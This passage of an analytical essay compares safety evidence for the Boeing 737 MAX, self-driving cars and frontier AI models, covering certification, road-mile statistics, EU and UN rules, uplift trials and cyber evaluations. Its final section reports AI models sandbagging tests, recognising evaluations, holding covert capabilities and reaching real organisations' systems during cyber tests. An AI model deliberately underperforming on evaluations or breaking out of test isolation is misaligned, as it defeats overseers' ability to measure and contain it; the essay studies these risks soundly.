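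The day before flight 610, another Lion Air crew landed the same aircraft safely after the same fault, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit who recognised the problem. Commentators who blamed the pilots and the airlines could point to that landing, but it shows only that the procedure could work, not that two pilots would reliably think of it within seconds. Inexperience is not a convincing explanation either, because the captain of flight 610 had more than 5,100 hours on 737s.

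The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX, considering all the alerts that could accompany a failure, and to have other manufacturers do the same for their airliners wherever they had assumed that pilots would respond promptly and correctly. It also asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators, develop validated methods for testing such assumptions, and write those methods into its rules. In the last two recommendations, it asked the FAA to set standards for cockpit tools that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and to require their installation.

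### A safety assessment of an earlier version

Boeing first designed MCAS on the MAX for high speeds, and had already used a version of the system on a military tanker derived from the 767. Flight tests then showed that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed.

The written safety assessment covered Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Review found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C. Boeing did have pilots try the hazard again in a motion simulator after the change, and they kept the same grade, but nobody had tested how pilots would cope with the accompanying alerts.

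Boeing said it left the assessment unchanged because it considered high speed the critical case and thought several false activations would be no worse than one, since the crew would return the stabiliser to its proper position after each. The second reason fails if the corrections are incomplete. For example, if each activation moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilots reversed 80% of that movement, half a degree would remain each time. After five activations and corrections, the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees out of position.

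Another internal analysis considered only the worst combination of sensor failures, with one sensor not working and the other giving false readings. Boeing had already rated this combination catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis therefore left out a single false reading, which is more likely than two simultaneous failures and which MCAS had made much more dangerous. Analyzing a worst case is useful when it covers all milder cases, as the pessimistic assumptions in reactor calculations are meant to do. Relying on the assessment of an earlier version, as AI developers also do, is safe only if someone checks whether later changes invalidate it.

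### Company employees who act for the regulator

The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve designs and decide on its behalf whether they meet the rules, rather than examining every document itself. Most aviation authorities delegate work in this way, partly because manufacturers employ many of the specialists. The Review accepted that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved.

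On the MAX, the FAA initially let Boeing's organisation approve about 40% of the certification plans and later delegated more, including system safety documents on MCAS. About 1,500 people worked in that organisation. The FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers, and was responsible for all of Boeing's airliner programmes. FAA staff knew that MCAS existed, but information about it reached different groups in fragments. According to the Review, closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

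The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that in 2013 one of these employees agreed to a plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. The committee also reported that one asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and that a concern about repeated activations came up in 2016 but did not reach the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

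Hours after its managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed based their decision on the earlier, weaker version, because they did not learn about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

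### Tests before the MAX returned to service

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and let it return to service in November 2020. FAA (2021), a preliminary summary of the agency's review, lists MCAS's dependence on one sensor and its repeated commands among the safety issues. Boeing's new software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree too much. It allows one activation each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and limits the stabilizer movement so that pilots can overcome it with the control column alone.

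The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes an independent group of safety, systems and flight-test experts the agency created to evaluate the redesign. FAA pilots flew a modified aircraft for three days in the summer of 2020, and airline pilots from several countries tried the new procedures in a simulator. Before an airline could put a grounded MAX back into service, it had to test the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors and fly it without passengers. Pilots also needed simulator training, which Boeing had designed the MAX programme to avoid.

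The flights were full-scale tests of how the modified aircraft handled. They could not show how an unprepared airline crew would respond to a false activation near the ground, because nobody can safely run that test with a real aircraft. That evidence still has to come from simulators, so the simulated failure must include the alerts as well as the stabilizer movement.

### The 2020 Act and the rules that followed

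In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Several of its provisions correspond directly to the failures on the MAX.

| Problem on the MAX | Requirement in the Act |
|---|---|
| FAA specialists lacked key details of MCAS | Manufacturers must disclose systems that can change an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command, explain how they can fail, and describe them in the manuals |
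| Boeing relied on poorly supported assumptions about pilots | The FAA must validate human-factors assumptions about a critical design feature before it delegates the findings on it |
| The safety assessment covered an earlier version | The FAA must write rules for derived airliners that require whole-aircraft assessments of significant changes, realistic pilot response times, and updates after further changes |
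| Authorised employees felt pressure | The FAA must approve new appointees, and companies may not interfere with their work |

These reforms have taken years to carry out. In April 2024, the FAA required aircraft manufacturers to run a formal system for finding and managing safety risks. In August 2024, it issued new rules on system safety assessments, based on recommendations an advisory group had made in 2001. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had called the older guidance "geriatric" and urged the FAA to replace it quickly.

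Delegation was harder to fix. An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the supervision of its authorised employees, which reduced opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

Congress also relaxed one of its own requirements. The Act barred the FAA from certifying any airliner without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. When two further versions of the MAX missed that deadline, Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety features. The compromise was defensible because pilots move between versions of the MAX, but it left the older alerting system in place.

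In July 2025, Elias and Tang (2025) of the Congressional Research Service still listed the FAA's steps on the certification changes among the matters Congress might examine. Reforming the Changed Product Rule also requires cooperation with regulators in other countries, because they follow a harmonised approach.

### The case for keeping derivative certification

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argued that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed" because an aircraft that complied with its rules had crashed twice. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also wanted extensive changes, but did not propose abolishing derivative certification. It noted that the world's airlines had averaged only one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. That record covers both new and derived designs, so it supports the certification system as a whole more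 than it supports derivative certification. The Review also found that the MAX's new electronic spoiler controls appeared to meet the related flight requirements, which suggests that the process could handle some substantial changes.

Certifying the MAX as a new type might have led to better cockpit alerts, but it would not by itself have corrected the assumption about pilots, because Boeing used the same assumptions on all its models. Keeping an existing design also has safety benefits when pilots already know it. Boeing used this argument to justify some of its exceptions, assuming that MAX pilots would be experienced on the previous 737. But some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had started on the MAX as a new pilot.

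The Review proposed instead to assume that a change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew, until the manufacturer shows otherwise. Manufacturers could still reuse old evidence if they explained why it remained valid. They would have to examine the parts that affect a change as well as the parts it affects. For MCAS, that would have brought the angle-of-attack sensors into the assessment.

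## Automated vehicles: simulation, track tests and road miles

Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS covered an earlier version of the software than the one the FAA certified. Developers of self-driving cars risk the same mistake with every update if they rely on tests of an earlier version. They first have to show that any version is safe enough. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving within stated limits, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. The obvious full-scale test is to put the system in real traffic and count the crashes.

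### 275 million miles without a death

Two researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, calculated in 2016 how long that would take. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used human drivers as the benchmark. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. The exact form of the 3/n bound, with miles in place of trials, gives the distance the cars must cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher:

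n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles.

The 275-million-mile figure applies only if nobody dies during the test. After one death the same method requires about 435 million miles, and after two about 578 million. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5% chance of passing the test with no deaths.

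Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed for stronger claims, and for injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths.

| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
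| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which is hard to defend as a step before release. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety".

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275 million figure does not depend on that distribution, but RAND also used it to estimate that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need five billion miles for an even chance of proving it. Such a fleet would have about 43 deaths over that distance, enough for the approximation to work. For a fleet 90% safer, however, the same formula gives only 31 million miles, although even a fleet with no deaths would need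 275 million. The objection is therefore right about very safe fleets, but correcting the error increases the number of miles needed to prove their safety.

### Larger fleets and new software

Fleets have grown since 2016. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites an International Energy Agency count of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025. At the pace Kalra and Paddock assumed, 8,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about two months. Each developer would need longer, because the cars belong to several companies and stop to charge and wait for passengers. More importantly, most of these miles come after the decision to carry the public, though they were supposed to support it.

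The calculation also assumes a fixed failure rate, but a software update can raise or lower that rate. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 cars at the same pace and replaces the software every month. Each version drives about 18 million miles, and a month without a death rules out only rates above 16 per 100 million miles, about 15 times the human rate. The developer never reaches 275 million miles if it restarts the count with each version, and adding the miles together assumes that the updates made no difference to safety.

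Adding together the road miles driven by the old and new versions is a reduced assessment in which the old version is the reference product. The developer can support it by replaying recorded traffic to the new version. But the other drivers in a recording cannot react, so the replay becomes less informative as soon as the new version drives differently from the old one. A simulation can include drivers who react, but someone then has to check the model of their behaviour.

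### What the European rules ask for

In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before its manufacturer may sell it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the approval rules for driverless vehicles in a defined area or on a fixed route, and for automated parking. The system must not increase the risk to passengers or other road users compared with human driving in a similar service. The regulation suggests a target of one death per ten million hours of operation, though a manufacturer may justify another measure. At 25 miles per hour, this equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, less than half of RAND's benchmark. Proving that a system meets this target through road driving alone would take about 750 million miles without a death.

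The regulation therefore combines several kinds of evidence. The manufacturer submits a written argument that it has identified and dealt with the hazards. The authority checks parts of the argument and chooses tests. On a track, a dummy pedestrian may cross the lane at 5 km/h, a cyclist may cross at 15 km/h, or the vehicle in front may brake hard to a standstill. The car must also not brake sharply for a harmless object such as a small branch. Testers feed false signals into individual components to see how the system responds, the kind of test that MCAS needed. The authority also checks how the vehicle behaves in real traffic.

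An audit covers the company, including how it tracks failures, releases software and supervises suppliers. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it. An audit is useful because it covers the process that will produce future updates. However, it is the most indirect of these kinds of evidence, because good procedures do not establish how safe a particular car is. Littlewood and Strigini made this objection to aviation's software standard.

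After approval, the manufacturer must report serious crashes without delay. It has a month to report other significant problems, such as a car driving outside its stated limits. Each year it must show that the vehicles perform as predicted in the assessment made before they went on sale, which lets the authority check that prediction.

The EU also limited the number of vehicles, allowing manufacturers to register no more than 1,500 of each type a year under rules in force since 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift this limit with automated valet parking, where the car drives itself to a parking space at no more than 30 km/h. That is a sensible place to start, because a low speed reduces the harm if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

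### When a simulation counts as evidence

Simulation is most useful for situations that are too dangerous or difficult to arrange on a track or in traffic. The 2022 regulation accepts it for these situations but not as a replacement for the required physical tests. The manufacturer must also show that the simulator is credible.

Validating a simulator starts with running the same situations in the simulator and in reality, then comparing measures such as how often the sensors detect an object, where the car is at each moment and when it begins to brake. Small differences can matter. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes at 6 m/s² and stops three metres short of a pedestrian in the simulator. If the simulated camera detects the pedestrian 0.3 seconds earlier than the real one would, the real car travels another 4.2 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 13 km/h. Comparing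 only braking distances would miss this error, because the simulator models the brakes accurately.

The manufacturer must then state the range in which the simulator is valid, listing the scenarios used to check it and the limits of their parameters. If the manufacturer has compared the simulator with reality only on dry roads in daylight, a thousand simulated miles in heavy rain prove little. The regulation requires the chosen scenarios to be sufficient for the simulator to perform the same way outside them, but a finite set of comparisons cannot guarantee that. Reactor codes have the same limitation, because engineers validate them on experiments much smaller than a power plant.

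Because simulators change too, the manufacturer must keep every version that produced data for approval and be able to trace each result to the version and settings used. Without these records, an engineer could improve the camera model in March and still rely on results from January without anyone noticing. If a simulator uses random events, the manufacturer must also be able to repeat a run exactly.

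The manufacturer also has to estimate how errors in the input data, the parameters and the model's structure affect the result, and leave a suitable safety margin. In the example above, an uncertainty of 0.3 seconds in recognition time would require a margin of more than four metres. Such a margin is better than the fixed allowance for hesitation in the MD-11 evacuation because it depends on a measured uncertainty.

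Independent review is the weakest of the conditions. The authority must assess the manufacturer's documents, but physical tests of the complete simulator are optional. The regulation also sets no general limit on the difference between simulation and reality, so the manufacturer proposes and justifies its own tolerance. A single limit could hardly suit both a radar model and a model of tyre grip, but without one, the authority needs enough expertise to recognise when a tolerance is too loose. It would be safer if authorities always chose some of the comparison tests themselves and kept them secret until the manufacturer had submitted its predictions.

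### The UN rules in late 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Under the rules, a system must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. This is a higher standard than matching the average for human drivers, which includes people who drive drunk or tired.

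The new global rules require evidence similar to the EU's. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers need an audited safety management system, simulation, track tests, real-world trials and monitoring after sale. Virtual tests must meet credibility criteria, and the manufacturer brings the evidence together in a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, contrasts this approach with a single pass mark for performance. RAND's arithmetic explains the choice, since no developer could show before release that its vehicles met a pass mark for deaths.

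The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer that gets a car approved in one country can sell it in the others without further checks. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, lists the 1958 version as UN Regulation 185. The United States, Canada and China voted for the version under the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

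UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, but Francois Guichard, secretary of the working party that drafted them, gave the date as January 2027. His date is probably more reliable, at least for Regulation 185.

Important details remained open. The *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) was still a draft, which the working party was to consider in September 2026. Separate talks concerned virtual tests as an optional alternative to physical ones in other UN vehicle rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, participants had not settled how credible a simulator must be, what qualifications authorities need or how to handle uncertainty and safety margins. These are also the points that the EU regulation leaves most to judgement. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN rules but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on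 Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that they are a beginning and do not definitively validate the technology.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

Evidence from road use is strongest for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In a 2025 paper in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, up to January 2025, with human driving on similar roads in the same places. Waymo had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or worse.

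The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Collisions of this type with a reported injury were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those with an airbag deployment were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types had a statistically significant increase.

These differences are too large to attribute to chance. By RAND's formula, 56.7 million miles should be enough to detect a reduction of about 31% in reported injuries. The comparison with human drivers is less certain, because people do not report every crash. Correcting for unreported injuries raises RAND's human figure from 77 to 103 per 100 million miles. The researchers also worked for Waymo, which supplied the mileage, though the crash reports came from a federal database.

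The study covers too few miles to establish the death rate. At the national average, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so they would have a better than even chance of causing none. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but this inference is an analytic proxy, and it could fail if the deaths come from a different kind of crash, for example on fast roads, where the cars have driven little. The study also averages over several versions of the software. It is good evidence about the service as Waymo ran it in those years, but weaker evidence about the next version, another company's cars or a city with snow.

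### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, struck her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. She was badly hurt but survived. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was.

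Pulling over after a minor collision is usually right, so the car would have passed a test that checked only whether it cleared the lane. The missing test was whether the car could locate the pedestrian after hitting her. Testing under the EU regulation could also miss this failure. The regulation says that after an accident the system must aim to stop the vehicle and then bring it to a standstill in the safest possible place. Its collision tests check whether the vehicle avoids people, although the general duty to avoid unreasonable risk would cover someone trapped underneath.

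California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had not at first shown it the footage of the car pulling over, but Cruise maintained it had played the full video. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars.

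The suspension took three weeks to impose, and the dispute over the video shows how much monitoring depends on the regulator seeing the whole record. The EU regulation partly addresses this by requiring vehicles to record collisions, emergency manoeuvres and the software version in use. The record is most useful if the authority can get it without already knowing what to ask for.

### Approval before sale and self-certification

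California could suspend Cruise because the state requires permits for driverless operation. Under federal law, by contrast, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards, a system called self-certification. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve a model before sale, but it can test vehicles afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. The federal standards were developed around equipment such as brakes and airbags, and a car can comply with them without anyone outside the company assessing how well its software drives.

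Self-certification lets developers release improvements quickly, which saves lives if the cars are already safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock warn that delaying a safer technology also leads to deaths. But self-certification lets the company that wants to sell the cars decide whether the substitute tests are good enough, and the public learns of a mistake only through crashes.

Type approval gives an outside authority a chance to find the mistake earlier. It would not necessarily have caught Cruise's error, since an authority can test only the situations that it or the manufacturer has thought of. Type approval is more useful for simulation, because an inaccurate simulator can produce millions of miles without a crash to reveal its error. Someone therefore has to check the simulator against physical tests before anyone relies on it.

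## Frontier AI: proxy tests for dangerous capabilities

An authority that doubts a car simulator can repeat some of the simulated runs on a track with a dummy pedestrian. Developers of frontier AI models have much less real-world evidence to check their tests against, because the harms they most need to rule out include engineered epidemics and attacks on power grids.

### The test nobody can run

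A full-scale test of a dangerous capability would measure how much more harm people cause with the model than without it. Researchers would recruit people who wanted to do harm, give half of them the model, let all of them attack real targets, and count the successful attacks in each group.

If the model were dangerous, a full-scale test would itself cause the disaster, and the participants would be committing crimes. The result would also be hard to generalise. An airliner maker can hire volunteers who resemble passengers, but the attackers who matter most are rare and secretive, and some work for governments. Attackers can also wait until somebody builds better tools around a released model, so a test at release would miss what the same model can do a year later.

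Developers therefore rely on analytic proxies and restricted tests. These are most realistic in cybersecurity, because engineers can build a network like a company's and let the model attack it, whereas biologists cannot start an epidemic as a test. The test network must be properly isolated from real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how the company's models gained access to the real systems of three organisations during such tests.

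### From exam questions to records of use

The table lists the main substitutes, starting with those furthest from real harm.

| Substitute | What evaluators do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Ask the model questions written by experts and mark the answers | Whether anyone could act on the answers |
| Automated task | Give the model tools and a small problem that a computer can grade | Long chains of steps |
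| Simulated environment | Let the model pursue a larger goal in an imitation of a real setting | Some of the obstacles in a real setting, such as defenders |
| Uplift trial | Compare how well people do a task with and without the model | The motives, skills and patience of real attackers |
| Records of use | Monitor a released model and investigate incidents | Anything nobody detects |

The order is approximate because it depends on how the harm would occur. A trial with novices is a poor test of a model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself. For that threat, a test on a simulated network is more realistic.

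Usage records are the only evidence here about real attackers, but most of them, like most robotaxi miles, accumulate after the release decision. A record that shows no misuse is also weak evidence of safety, because successful attackers have reason to hide. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model after publishing the files.

### The inability argument

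The simplest safety case built on these tests argues that the model cannot enable the harm, even with no safeguards at all. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote this argument out for cyberattacks. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). In their main example, a non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Starting from the test result, the argument needs six premises:

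1. The model scored below a set threshold on short hacking exercises, and the evaluators made no serious mistakes in running or interpreting the test.
2. The evaluators brought out everything the model could do.
3. They tested it in the ways an attacker might use it, for example as an adviser to a person or as an agent working alone.
4. The exercises are good proxies. A model that scores below the threshold would be of little help against real systems.
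5. The developer tested the easiest routes to harm, so a model that fails on those will also fail on harder ones.
6. If attackers use the model to invent a new kind of attack, the developer will notice and respond in time.

If all six are true, releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.

Only the first premise is mainly a test result, and the others need separate evidence. For the fourth, Goemans and colleagues would ideally have evaluators measure how non-experts and apprentices score on the exercises using only internet search. The evaluators could then set the threshold at the score where a non-expert begins to perform like an apprentice. For the sixth, the developer would need monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure makes a shutdown unlikely. *Declare and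 Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and justify such assumptions in any safety plan that depends on evaluations.

The template treats each claim as simply true or false, although its authors suggest attaching probabilities in future. Suppose a developer is 95% sure of each premise and the doubts are independent. The chance that all six hold is

0.95⁶ ≈ 74%

The argument by itself supports only about 74% confidence, however convincing the test result looks. This does not mean that the model has a 26% chance of being dangerous, since it may be harmless even if a premise is false.

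The fifth premise, that the same tasks are easy or hard for models and people, seems especially doubtful. Experts misjudge difficulty even for people, as the laboratory trial described below found.

### Elicitation

The second premise concerns elicitation. A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because evaluators prompted it poorly, gave it no tools or stopped too soon. Goemans and colleagues describe the most demanding standard, in which evaluators try many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and connect it to software that lets it plan and act over many steps. They also fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of the task done well. They repeat this process on practice problems until no avoidable failures remain and further effort brings little improvement.

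How much of this is necessary depends on the attacker. A novice will probably type questions into a chat window, but a government may have a private collection of software flaws and can train the model on it. Evaluators cannot reproduce that, so Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the threshold lower, as a safety margin. It is hard to know how large the margin should be. Reactor engineers also use pessimistic assumptions in place of exact values, but they have decades of experiments to check them against. Nobody has comparable data on how much better a model will perform once thousands of people have spent a year improving the tools around it.

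A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024. By 2026 Anthropic considered it possible that its models recognise tests more often than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Such evaluation awareness would make sandbagging easier.

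### Written tests and laboratory work

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests asking what any AI evaluation measured and which claims that measurement supports. In biology, written tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test measure how well a model answers expert-written questions in technical language. By 2025, frontier models had outperformed experts on several such tests. If that result carried over to laboratory work, novices with a model should do much better at it than novices without one.

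Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in the largest published uplift trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to have access to frontier models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet only. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that imitated the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions, and their only instruction was safety training and a short course on using AI models. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

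The researchers chose models that scored well on written biology tests and ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. They did this partly to elicit the models' full capabilities, since a trial with the filters on would have tested the safeguards as well as the help the models could give.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with the models completed them (5.2%), compared with five without the models (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was 0.24 to 2.62, so the result was compatible with the models reducing the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

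So few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, while a separate panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Those with the models also succeeded about six days earlier. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with the models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

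The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI assistance multiplies the chance of success in a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis makes better use of the data than the main comparison, but the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than an analysis planned in advance. A developer using this trial in a safety case should use the upper end of the interval instead of the 1.42 estimate, because the case must hold even if the true effect is large.

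Hong and colleagues suggest that the models' high scores translated into so little practical help because a novice often cannot word a precise question or recognise a wrong answer. In the DNA assembly task, the models frequently recommended the wrong materials, and participants who used the models requested the right materials no more often than those who did not. Some of the work depends on skills that people learn more easily by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

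The trial may also understate the risk. Two-fifths of participants with AI access never uploaded an image, and people who know the models better might get more from them. However, participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. The models have since improved, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Other simplifications tend to make the trial overstate the risk, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project.

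A high score on a written test is weak evidence that a model would help a novice in the laboratory. A low completion rate in one trial is also weak evidence that later models, or more skilled users, would do no better.

### Short exercises and a simulated network

In cybersecurity, the common short test is a capture-the-flag exercise. The model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text, so a computer can grade the result. Goemans and colleagues used these exercises as the proxy in their template.

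In the spring of 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on short exercises and a simulated company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each exercise tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real attack combines dozens of steps across many computers.

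A full attack on the simulated network, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

Nobody could have calculated from the exercise scores that the model would finish all 32 steps three times in ten. If every step were as hard as an expert exercise, and the model had one try at each, its chance of finishing would be 0.73³², or about one in 24,000. To finish three times in ten with one try at each step, it would have to succeed at each about 96% of the time. Evidently many steps are easier than an expert exercise, or the model can recover from its mistakes. A short exercise does not measure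 how well a model recovers from mistakes over many hours, which may matter as much as expert skill on a real network.

Ten attempts also leave wide uncertainty. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. AISI later reported that a newer version of the same model had succeeded in six of ten attempts, but the difference between three and six could easily be chance. The newer version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, solved The Last Ones in three of ten.

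The earlier failure on Cooling Tower shows how a clear test result can be weak evidence. The network was meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer systems it had to get through first. AISI pointed out that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, but an evaluator who looked only at the final score could have concluded that it was.

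The computing budget also affected the results. AISI let the models read and write up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text). Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and AISI expects it would do better with a larger budget. A failure under a fixed budget is therefore evidence only about what an attacker could achieve for that amount of money, and attackers may be able to afford more in the future.

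AISI concluded from these successes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it is inside the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The practice networks have no active defenders and lack security tools that companies often use, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack.

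These simplifications matter less when a model fails. If a well-elicited model cannot take over an undefended network, it will probably do no better against a defended one. An easy simulation can therefore support an inability argument only while models fail it.

The template's example depended on a model being unable to raise a non-expert to apprentice level in cybersecurity. Developers can no longer truthfully claim this about the most capable models, which solve most expert exercises and can take over a practice network alone. They could still argue that these models cannot break into well-defended systems, but a test on a network without defences provides no evidence for that.

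The same success makes the tests less useful as measurements. AISI expects that undefended networks will no longer be hard enough to distinguish between the best models, and is building defended ones. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has a similar problem. It measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the longest task that a model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A developer can still learn that a model has passed 16 hours, but not by how much, so it cannot tell how much safety margin remains below a higher limit.

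### What a clean result is worth

When a model has the ability to cause harm, its developer has to argue that safeguards will stop people from using that ability, or that the model will behave well anyway. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines several arguments about the risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes. They include claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that harm from known misbehaviour is likely to be low, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The report lists, as one limitation, that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

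A common way to test safeguards and behaviour is to send the model many harmful requests and count the harmful answers. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a count of zero shows, using the same bound as in the case of the surgeons who reported operations without a death. The paper is a preprint by a single researcher at the security company APIsec, but the arithmetic is simple enough to check.

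AdvBench, a widely used public collection, contains 520 harmful requests. If a model answers all of them safely, and the requests are independent, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful answers is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. That limit may be low enough for rude language, but if a million people ask a model for help with a weapon, a rate of one in 174 would mean more than 5,000 harmful answers.

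Kaur also compares two possible models, one of which gives harmful answers half as often as the other. Suppose the worse one does so once in 100 requests. It would produce 520 clean answers with probability 0.99⁵²⁰, or 0.54%. The better one would do so with probability 0.995⁵²⁰, or 7.4%. By Bayes' rule, the clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the better model by

0.074 / 0.0054 ≈ 13.7

The same calculation for rarer harms gives much weaker evidence:

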